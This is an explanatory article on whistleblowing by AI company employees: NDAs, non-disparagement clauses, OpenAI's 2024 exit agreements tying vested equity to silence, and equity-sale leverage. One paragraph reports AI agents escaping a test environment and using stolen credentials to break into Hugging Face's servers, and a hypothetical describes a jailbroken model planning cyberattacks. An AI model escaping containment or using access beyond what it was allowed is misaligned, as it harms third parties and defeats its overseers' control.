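# Whistleblowing, Nondisclosure Agreements and Legal Protection for AI Employees

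## What is whistleblowing, and what binds AI employees to silence?

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone, inside or outside the organisation, who may be able to act on it. The practice is old in government, finance and aviation, but it became a distinct subject in artificial intelligence only around 2024. The few companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called "frontier developers". Their employees often learn of a risk before anyone outside does. Whether they can disclose it depends on the contracts they signed, the shares they hold, the employment law that covers them and how much they fear losing their jobs.

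*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives the definition of whistleblowing that most scholars use: the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. The practices need not be illegal, which matters a good deal for AI. The discloser must lack the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels a dangerous project is not a whistleblower. People whose job is to find fault, such as safety testers at AI companies, can still qualify. Near and Miceli mention a Defense Department auditor who reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts and, by his own account, was then transferred against his will.

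Scholars disagreed about whether a complaint made only inside an organisation counts as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli included such complaints because, they argued, a report to anyone shows the organisation that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and means to stop it. Writers on AI mostly follow them. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, treat the employer as the first of three levels of recipient, ahead of government and the public. The philosopher Sissela Bok instead defined whistleblowing by the subject of the complaint. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980), she describes the whistleblower as sounding an alarm about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest, which would exclude a dispute over one's own bonus.

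Much whistleblowing has no legal protection. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Punishing someone for a disclosure, whether by dismissal, demotion or something subtler, is called retaliation.

### Leaks, dissent and resignations

In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. According to Wilson and colleagues, they alleged, among other things, that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. This is a clear case of whistleblowing in AI that meets every part of the definition, because insiders alleged wrongdoing to a body with power to act on it.

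Leaking is the unauthorised release of confidential information, usually anonymously and usually to a journalist. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps insiders raise concerns, identified sixteen cases in about a year, up to February 2026, in which insiders anonymously took AI safety concerns to journalists. Brian Martin, who studies the suppression of dissent, regards such leaks as a kind of whistleblowing and uses "leaking in the public interest" and "anonymous whistleblowing" interchangeably. That seems right for a leak that exposes a danger, though it does not fit the leak of a launch date.

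Internal dissent is disagreement voiced to colleagues or superiors. Near and Miceli do not count mere suggestions for improvement as whistleblowing, but the boundary is unclear because an objection to a product may also be a warning about it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that a senior safety executive at OpenAI objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns, and that the company fired her within weeks, in January 2026. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

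Public resignation combines what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. On September 9, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days that followed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Such a resignation gives the public a well-placed person's judgement, but it may not reveal any facts the company had withheld. If it doesn't, it is not whistleblowing in the strict sense.

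People can disagree about whether an employee's disclosure was authorised work or a mishandling of secrets. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident, and that talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

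### What insiders can see

AI insiders matter in particular because of what they know. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how adequate the safeguards are and how likely various harms may be. Employees see models months before release, see test results that the company chose not to publish, and hear about incidents soon after they happen. Outsiders get the model at release, along with whatever the developer chose to publish about it.

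Governments are poorly placed to close this gap alone. Wilson and colleagues cite the speed of development, the opacity of the models and a shortage of qualified technical staff in government agencies. Oversight has improved somewhat since the letter. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state, and outside evaluators such as METR now sometimes get access to the companies. But developers write their own protocols, and METR investigated OpenAI's incident at OpenAI's request.

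The other half of the argument is that many of the dangers insiders fear break no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company trains a new model that outperforms its rivals. A routine internal test then shows that, with some "jailbreaking" (prompting designed to defeat a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain beforehand whether the company has broken the law. If an employee had quietly told a government agency and the company then fired them, it is doubtful that they would have had legal recourse.

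Something similar has since happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk in advance and warned a government body. Before the break-in, which was a crime, that employee would mostly have been reporting a worry that the test environment might not hold.

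### The restraints

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive who wrote a memoir critical of the company, said in a London lecture in November 2026 that the technology industry "has learned to buy silence by contract". Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) relays the remark from the Guardian. Equity, at-will employment and sponsored visas may keep employees quiet just as effectively as contracts, though none of them requires a promise of silence.

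Employees sign a confidentiality agreement, or nondisclosure agreement (NDA), when they join a company. It forbids them to share confidential information, whether or not the information reflects badly on the company, and it still binds them after they leave. Its wording is often so broad that staff cannot tell what they may say to whom. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the agreements anyway. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) raises the same worry that staff may withhold information from external reviewers for fear of breach, even when the company has invited the reviewers.

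A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that is true and based on public information. If a former employee writes that the testing described in a safety report on the company's website was inadequate, they disclose nothing confidential and so do not breach an NDA, but they do breach a non-disparagement clause. Some companies ask employees to sign the clause when they leave. Many of Google DeepMind's London staff had to accept one to be hired, according to 24 Канал's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of reporting by The Washington Post. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes the restriction as lifelong, and reports Google's reply that it has changed the contracts of new hires and does not apply the clause to people who have left.

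A release of claims is an agreement, signed at the end of a job, in which the employee gives up the right to sue, usually in return for payment. A release alone does not forbid anyone to speak, but a person who has signed one can generally no longer sue over, say, a demotion that followed a safety complaint. Companies may also include promises of silence in the exit papers, as OpenAI did until 2024, when it pressed departing employees to sign or lose equity they had already earned. An arbitration clause, signed at the start of a job, has a similar effect because it commits the employee to take any future dispute to a private arbitrator, out of public view.

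Equity is a share in the company or its profits, which companies normally grant as part of a job offer and add to later. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Employees who lose their jobs lose the equity they have yet to receive, and under some contracts may also lose the equity they have already earned, called vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. When everyone on a team holds shares, an employee's warning that delays a launch or lowers the company's value also costs their friends money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* treats such collective rewards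 as a source of self-censorship.

At-will employment, the ordinary arrangement in the United States, lets an employer dismiss someone at any time for any reason that the law does not specifically prohibit. It applies from the first day, and offer letters commonly restate it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work on these terms and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them. Because the employer need not give a reason, an employee who suspects retaliation has to work out why they were dismissed. Retaliation can also take forms other than dismissal. Another respondent in the survey that Wilson and colleagues quote expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, which would be even harder to prove.

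Many AI workers in the United States are not citizens, and those whose employers sponsor their visas have more to lose if they are dismissed. They could also lose the right to stay in the country, and, as Ganz and Koch point out, may then find it difficult to file a retaliation claim, let alone see it through.

How many of these threats would hold up in court is uncertain. Bullock and Arnold think that a suit against a genuine whistleblower for breaching an NDA might well fail. Even so, the prospect of being sued by one of the richest companies in the world is enough to deter an employee from speaking out. Silence caused by fear of punishment is called a chilling effect, even when the threat is unenforceable or no punishment follows.

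### Who can receive a concern

An insider who decides to speak has a choice of listeners. They run roughly from the nearest to the most distant:

1. A manager. This is the ordinary route, and it has a trap in it. A safety researcher who reports a bad test result is doing the job, and Ganz and Koch warn that US states do not consistently protect such "duty speech".
2. An internal hotline or compliance channel. Microsoft offers its staff one with an option of anonymity and a promise against retaliation, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records. OpenAI's channels, when Transformer examined them, ran through its legal team, whose lawyers would also have to defend the company.
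3. The board of directors, which can overrule management.
4. A regulator or other public authority, such as the SEC or a state attorney general.
5. A legislator. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI's technical staff, testified at a US Senate hearing in September 2024, where, according to Untold Mag, he raised the need to protect insiders who flag acts that are lawful but endanger the public.
6. An outside organisation, for instance an independent evaluator or a watchdog group.
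7. The press.
8. The public at large, through a post, an open letter or a book.

Legal protection usually shrinks along this order. According to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA*, SB 53 covers only reports to supervisors, internal channels, the state attorney general and federal authorities. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect warnings made inside the company or to government officials, but Bullock and Arnold observe that it would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice protects going public when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed. They decline to recommend the same for the United States because it would be unprecedented there.

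Some American securities law protects only employees who report to the regulator, so an employee who tells only a manager may be worse off than one who goes straight to the SEC. Protection also depends on who is reporting. Private companies build most frontier models, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones. It treats the position of contractors as a central open question.

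This order is uncomfortable because the least protected disclosures may be the most likely to get something done. A third respondent to the survey thought an anonymous approach to journalists might work best for an urgent and significant concern, but preferred a more structured channel if one existed. That view is not unreasonable, but these are individual remarks reported without counts, so they cannot show how common it is.

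### What companies may rightly keep secret

Employers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. The most familiar is to protect trade secrets, meaning confidential business information that gives a company an edge over its competitors. At an AI developer, this includes training methods that may have been very expensive to discover. Bullock and Arnold, who favour strong protection for whistleblowers, accept that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee hand such methods to a rival without penalty. Still, the conflict between protecting trade secrets and protecting whistleblowers is limited. Wilson and colleagues argue that the finding of a substantial risk may not be a trade secret, even though the way the company runs the safety test might be. When the evidence has to include a trade secret, US trade-secret law allows an insider to share it in confidence with a government official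 or a lawyer, but not with the press, in order to report a suspected violation of law.

Security is a stronger reason for confidentiality, and more specific to AI. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A public warning that a company protects its weights poorly puts pressure on the company to fix the problem, but it also alerts thieves to the weakness. Publishing dangerous technical details, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, carries a similar risk. In its safety framework, Microsoft promises to publish its risk findings with care to minimise "information hazards", or facts whose spread can do harm. An insider who cares about safety has good reason to want the same care.

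Confidentiality also protects candour within teams. People who expect to read their half-formed doubts in a newspaper will stop writing them down, and safety work depends on such doubts. OpenAI appealed to something like this when it defended the October dismissals, saying that its work needs "a high degree of trust". The three researchers replied, in effect, that the dismissals had damaged that trust, because colleagues who see critics leave in this way become less willing to disagree openly. Both can be true, which makes candour the hardest of these interests to weigh. It is a reason to keep a team's working discussions confidential, and also a reason not to punish the people who take part in them.

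*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concedes most of this. It accepts that companies may protect trade secrets, that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that concerns should first go through an adequate anonymous process once one exists. It rejects a ban on criticism, which is where the employers' case is weakest. Trade secrets, model weights and hazardous details are reasons for some kind of NDA, but not for a clause that stops a former employee from using public facts to criticise what the company itself has published.

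## How did OpenAI tie vested equity to silence?

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a release of claims to keep their vested equity, and the release included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed this on May 17, 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Five days later her employer, Vox, published a second story by her, along with exit letters, releases and parts of the agreement that governed the staff's equity.

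### How a release became a ban on criticism

OpenAI's staff held "profit participation units" rather than ordinary shares, through companies named Aestas. The units gave them a claim on future profits but no vote. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), units normally vested over four years, with a quarter vesting on the first anniversary and the rest in monthly instalments after that. Technology workers generally regard vested equity as their own, much like salary they have already been paid.

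Section 7.5(c) of the agreement undercut that assumption by giving departing employees 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company. If they didn't sign, the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones, effective the day they left, and they would have to return any profits it had paid them on those units since then. In an exit letter, OpenAI (2024) repeated that anyone who wanted to keep vested units had 60 days to sign a release.

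The terms described so far required departing employees to give up only the right to sue, though the penalty for refusing was unusually large. The General Release that OpenAI drew up for them to sign went much further. Paragraph 14 barred them from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The ban had no end date and no exception for true statements.

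Paragraph 10 required employees to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but if a parent or spouse repeated the terms to anyone else, the employee was liable for the breach. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. But the wording covers only the terms and the settlement amount, so departing employees could perhaps have admitted to signing something. They could not have explained to outsiders that it stopped them from criticising OpenAI, and outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment.

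Former employees who signed could still lose their equity. Under paragraph 11, anyone who broke the agreement would be liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, and OpenAI could recover the equity as well as its legal fees. In principle, someone could have lost their equity over one critical blog post published years after signing.

The release still let employees give information to state and federal agencies, though they waived any money they might receive as a result. They also kept any labour law rights that a private contract cannot remove, and they could speak about sexual harassment unless they were the accused. Reporting to government remained in dispute despite these exceptions, and in July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC about the company's restrictions on them. The exceptions were mostly of no use to a former employee who wanted to write an article or talk to a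 reporter.

OpenAI also pressed employees to sign quickly. The release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days, although the Aestas agreement allowed 60. In two cases that Vox reviewed, employees given the seven-day limit asked for more time. One asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". The other asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

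Most people gave in. One person refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, dropping its threat to cancel his units but warning that he would be excluded from future share sales.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans). In a statement that June, reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote that the exit papers and his exchanges with OpenAI had made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife thought hard about it and decided that being free to speak later mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company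 accepted his decision.

TIME put the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose at approximately $2 million. Kokotajlo gave no dollar amount when he discussed it on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, after a user called simeon_c suggested that funders compensate him. He said the equity was hard to value but probably came to about 85 percent of his family's net worth. When another user asked what he meant, he clarified that the family had 15 left for every 85 in equity, which would make the units worth nearly six times the rest of the family's net worth. Both figures are estimates, because a private company's units have no exchange price.

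After his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, but he kept the right to criticise OpenAI using public information and his own opinions. He wrote on LessWrong at the time that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. His case illustrates how the clause took away people's right to criticise the company before they knew whether they would ever have anything to say.

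### What the executives knew

OpenAI responded to Piper's first story by saying that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. Asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in a post on X on May 18 that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

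The documents that Vox published four days later had executives' signatures on them. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, dated April 10, 2023, in three places: for the company's manager, for its members and as attorney for the existing members. The exit letter had the names of two executives on it, Diane Yoon, vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel and by May 2024 chief strategy officer. The release was in the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

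Altman may have been telling the truth about what he knew, since a signature does not prove that the signer read every clause. The 60-day rule is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers prepare. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the exit letter is short, its sentence about vested units is plain and he was the company's senior lawyer. In a message to staff that reached Vox, he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, said that the team had caught it about a month earlier and took the blame for the delay. When Vox asked how such clauses could have entered the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress caused to "great people who have worked hard for us" but did not answer directly.

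Nothing in the published documents contradicts the claim that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested units, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds. A company does not need to carry out a threat if nearly everyone complies, and the people who signed had no way of knowing that OpenAI would not carry it out.

### The withdrawal

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI sent a memo to former employees and shared it with current ones. In the copy CNBC (2024) saw, OpenAI wrote that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed an agreement. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or the non-solicitation terms, which restrict former employees from recruiting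 the company's staff. A spokesperson said OpenAI would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. If the memo's assurance covered everyone, Kokotajlo had kept the units he thought he had given up.

OpenAI released former employees from their nondisparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI did not publish a list of those who remained bound.

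Some recipients were also troubled by the form of the release. Paragraph 19 of the General Release required any change to the agreement to be in a document signed by both parties, but OpenAI had sent an email. The wording also varied. OpenAI told some former employees that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while it released at least one person, who had worked there in 2017 before it granted equity, outright but only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Zvi objected that stating an intention not to enforce an agreement is very different from revoking it. That is legally correct, although OpenAI would have struggled to go back on a written promise to hundreds of people.

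Former employees told Vox that they were still nervous because the Aestas agreement gave OpenAI other powers over their equity. Vox described one clause as allowing the company to reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero. The clause is somewhat narrower than that, because the company must first remove the person as a member on one of several listed grounds, such as a good-faith finding that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. The company could still try to use that test against a prominent critic.

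### Checking who was free to speak

Outsiders could not easily tell whom OpenAI had released, because people still bound by the secrecy clause could not say that they were. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from the weeks after the memo, proposed that former employees who were free to speak say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest more informative. The idea came from "warrant canaries", notices in which some internet companies state that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a company takes its notice down, customers can infer that it may have received such a demand.

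The post came with a list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. Some people on the list worked on AI policy or safety testing, including at the US and British governments' AI safety institutes, where a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would be a serious conflict of interest. Being on the list did not mean that someone had signed. Several people replied that they never had, and three of them were removed from the post's examples.

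Five out of 500 is a poor measure of how many people OpenAI had released. The former employee from 2017 explained that their email had lifted the ban on criticism without clearly lifting the duty of secrecy, so they asked the human resources department for permission before mentioning it. Others may have kept quiet because they did not want to join a public controversy. Piper commented under the post that she was confident the release was wide. About half a dozen former employees whom she had known before the memo all told her later that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed the same. She wrote that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the email but could get a release by asking. She knew of no one who had signed after 2019 and been left out, except people with mutual agreements. She included OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever in that group and thought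 the former OpenAI staff who led Anthropic probably belonged to it too.

Piper's evidence is better than the count because it comes from people who told a reporter in private what they would not post under their own names. Its main gap is the mutual agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the ordinary agreements until shortly before, guessed that the mutual agreements covered only Anthropic's founders and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

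### Could OpenAI have enforced the clause?

OpenAI withdrew the clause before any public ruling tested it, so any judgment about whether it was enforceable has to rest on the documents and general principles of contract law. Beth Barnes, who leads research at METR and signed the release when she left OpenAI, said she later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

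The main difficulty for OpenAI was that employees may have received nothing in return for signing. In contract law, a promise is normally binding only if the other side gives something for it, called consideration, and giving what one already owes does not usually count. The General Release lists a single benefit, that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". If the units already belonged to the employee, OpenAI was offering nothing new. A departing employee with no vested units who signed the same form received nothing.

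By contrast, OpenAI offered Leopold Aschenbrenner equity he had not yet earned. Zvi recounts from an interview with Aschenbrenner that the company fired him just before his first equity vested and offered him close to $1 million of it if he signed the exit papers. He refused, but the equity would have been a real payment for his promise.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that employees had never owned their vested units outright, because the grant had always required them to sign a release or lose the units. Letting employees keep the units therefore gave them something of value. This argument has some force for an ordinary release of claims, which the equity papers did mention, but it is much weaker for the ban on criticism.

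The earlier Aestas agreement describes the required document as a general release of claims concerning matters "up to and including the time" of departure. A general release ordinarily settles past disputes and does not restrict what a person may say for the rest of their life. Someone who read their equity papers carefully on joining could have expected to give up the right to sue one day, but would have had little reason to expect limits on their speech. Employers usually introduce new terms during a job by offering continued employment in exchange, which OpenAI could not offer to people who were leaving.

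A lawyer for OpenAI would have pointed out that the same clause required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The clause also listed three kinds of rights that the company could not make a leaver give up: indemnification, certain profits that it should already have paid out, and rights concerning anything that happened after the departure. This list could imply that the company was free to make other demands. But the employee seems to have the stronger argument, because it would be odd if a power to approve the form of a release let OpenAI add any obligation it liked, and the third item suggests that the drafters meant the release to cover past events.

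The way OpenAI obtained signatures would also have hurt its case. In paragraph 9, employees declared that they were signing voluntarily and without duress, and that they had used a lawyer or chosen not to. An arbitrator might have given that declaration little weight after reading emails in which the company refused an extra week to people who wanted legal advice.

These objections all apply less strongly to the mutual agreements. If OpenAI also promised not to disparage the person leaving, that person received something they did not already have. The agreements OpenAI kept in force were therefore probably the ones it had the best chance of enforcing.

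The scope of the release was also disputed. In paragraph 14 the employee agreed "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship with" its current or prospective staff, founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors or investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* read this as a ban on practically anything that might damage the company's business, perhaps including support for a regulation that lowered its value. Hilton thought it was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships for themselves. His reading fits the text better, because the sentence is about relationships with particular groups and does not mention the company's value. The inclusion of investors leaves some doubt, since damaging enough criticism might drive one away. Courts often resolve such doubts against whoever drafted the contract, but in paragraph 22 the parties agreed not to read the release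 strictly for or against either side.

Barnes had also read the non-disparagement clause narrowly. She recalled assuming, when she signed, that it could not possibly allow OpenAI to sue her for saying something true and reasonable. She and Hilton both thought such a lawsuit would have done the company more harm than good.

All this would have only partly reassured someone with seven days to decide. OpenAI could cancel a departing employee's units on its own books without going to court, and the employee would have had to sue to get them back. Someone who signed and later spoke out would have faced private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser generally paid both sides' legal fees. Barnes, however, said that financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that the agreement had influenced her mainly because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word. She thought that ordinary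 confidentiality agreements, and the informal ways AI companies can make life difficult for critics and their colleagues, did more to suppress criticism than the non-disparagement clause did.

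## How does private-company equity discourage speech?

In May 2024 OpenAI promised never to cancel vested units, but it still decided who could sell them. It had already threatened to use that power against a former employee who refused its first exit papers. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a passage of Vox's reporting in which he called such methods a "legal retaliation toolbox". Altman's assurance on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" was about owning the units, so it did not resolve who could sell them.

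Shareholders in a listed company can normally sell their shares on any trading day, but employees of an unlisted company need their employer's permission to sell, as TechCrunch explained in a 2024 report on the rocket maker SpaceX. Until they get it, they cannot use even $2 million of vested equity to pay a mortgage or a lawyer. Some employees also owe tax on shares they cannot yet sell.

### How a tender offer works

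Permission to sell usually comes through a tender offer, an organised sale in which a private company's staff may sell equity to approved buyers. The company chooses the date, settles a price with the buyers, decides whom to invite and caps the amount each person may sell. It gives the invited sellers financial information in confidence, and they decide how much to offer. The buyers may be outside investors or the company itself. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, named SoftBank and Thrive Capital among the investors in a planned OpenAI sale.

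American law gives private companies wide freedom over employee share sales. Axios' *Rippling bans share sales by ex-employees who now work for rivals* (2024) points out that a private company need not hold a tender offer, and that most companies that do exclude former employees. Rippling, a maker of workplace software, barred former staff who worked for any of eight rivals from a $590 million sale. The remaining holders wanted to sell more than $2 billion of shares, so many of them must have sold less than they hoped.

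### Pressure without a gag clause

The simplest way for a private company to punish a critic is to exclude them from share sales. OpenAI told departing employees in their exit papers that anyone who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Sellers also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". SpaceX reserved the right to ban people for breaking its written policies or for "an act of dishonesty against the company". Although none of these conditions mentions criticism, they let the company decide whether a former employee's critical article breached a confidentiality policy.

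A company can also limit how quickly former staff sell their equity. In at least two of OpenAI's tenders, former employees could sell up to $2 million each and current employees up to $10 million, and the former employees usually had to wait months longer. OpenAI aimed to hold about one tender a year. At a constant price, a former employee would have needed five rounds, or about five years, to sell the $10 million of units that a current employee could sell in one, and would have had to stay on good terms with the company throughout.

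OpenAI excluded people who had joined competitors from its official tenders, and they instead sold directly to the company or to investors it had approved. OpenAI explained that it had to give all participants in a tender the same information, which had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. That is a fair reason to exclude a rival's employees, but it would not justify excluding a critic who had gone to work at a university.

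A repurchase right lets a company buy back shares even if the owner doesn't want to sell. SpaceX could do this within six months of an employee's departure for any reason, and it could pay $0 per share if it had fired the person "for cause". Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, told TechCrunch that start-ups do not usually claim such a right over vested shares except against people dismissed for misconduct. A former SpaceX employee said the company's terms "keep everyone under their control, even if they have left the company".

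OpenAI's equity documents let it redeem a former employee's units "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion" for their fair market value. Former employees worried that this price could be $0, because they had to file a US tax form valuing each grant at $0 when they received it. The worry was understandable but probably excessive, since a unit that shares only in future profits can be worth nothing when granted and much more later, and OpenAI told CNBC that it had never forced a repurchase at $0. Even at a fair price, though, a forced sale can make a former employee miss later gains. OpenAI's valuation rose from a little over $80 billion in mid-2024 to $852 billion in August 2026, so anyone it had bought out in 2024 would have missed most of that increase.

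Transfer restrictions close off the other ways an employee might raise money from shares, such as finding a private buyer, borrowing against them, or taking cash now in exchange for a promise to hand them over later. OpenAI (2025) treats all of these as void without its written consent and warns that they may invalidate the equity itself. Anthropic (2026), before its listing, similarly refused to recognise any transfer that its board had not approved. Both companies were mainly warning investors about fraudulent sellers, and a private company has ordinary reasons to control who owns it. But the restrictions also mean that a critic excluded from the tender cannot sell elsewhere without the company's approval.

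Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was playing "hardball" but that many other companies did too, since private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over their equity. He seems to be right, so an AI company can gain leverage over its staff through their equity without intending to silence anyone.

### What OpenAI promised about equal access

In late May 2024 a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude people from tenders "under any circumstances", and if so, which ones. He wrote that he and others needed answers before they could feel safe from retaliation through their vested equity. He had received no reply when CNBC reported on the email in June. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company had offered "all eligible" current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. But the company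 decided who was eligible, and an equal price does little to help someone who may sell only a fifth as much as others.

OpenAI gave way later that month. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), it promised current and former staff the same sales limit, opened its official tenders to people working for competitors, and said it would not force redemptions at fair market value. Current staff would still come first if holders offered more shares than the buyers wanted. In Rippling's sale, holders offered more than three dollars of shares for every dollar of purchases, which suggests how much that priority can matter. OpenAI also left open whether former staff could join its "donation rounds", in which employees gave vested equity to charity and received a tax benefit. In CNBC's account, it did not drop the condition that sellers comply with company policies.

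OpenAI seems to have kept its main promise. Fortune (2024) reported that the looser rules applied to a tender late that year, and raised the possibility that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might sell any OpenAI shares he owned. Former staff took part again in August 2026, when OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. If OpenAI is willing to buy shares from its rivals' employees, excluding a critic would be awkward, though still possible.

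### Illustration: the expected cost of speaking

In an example with invented numbers, a former employee has $2 million of vested units and could sell them all at the next tender. If she publicly criticizes the company, there is a 10 percent chance that it will exclude her from every sale until it lists on a stock exchange five years later. The price of the units does not change in this example, and she discounts future money at 10 percent a year, so $1.10 next year is worth $1 to her now.

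Receiving $2 million in five years is then worth $2 million ÷ 1.1⁵, or about $1.24 million, today. Exclusion would cost her the difference, about $758,000, so at a 10 percent chance the expected cost is roughly $76,000. If the company never lists its shares and never lifts the exclusion, she loses the full $2 million, and the expected cost rises to $200,000.

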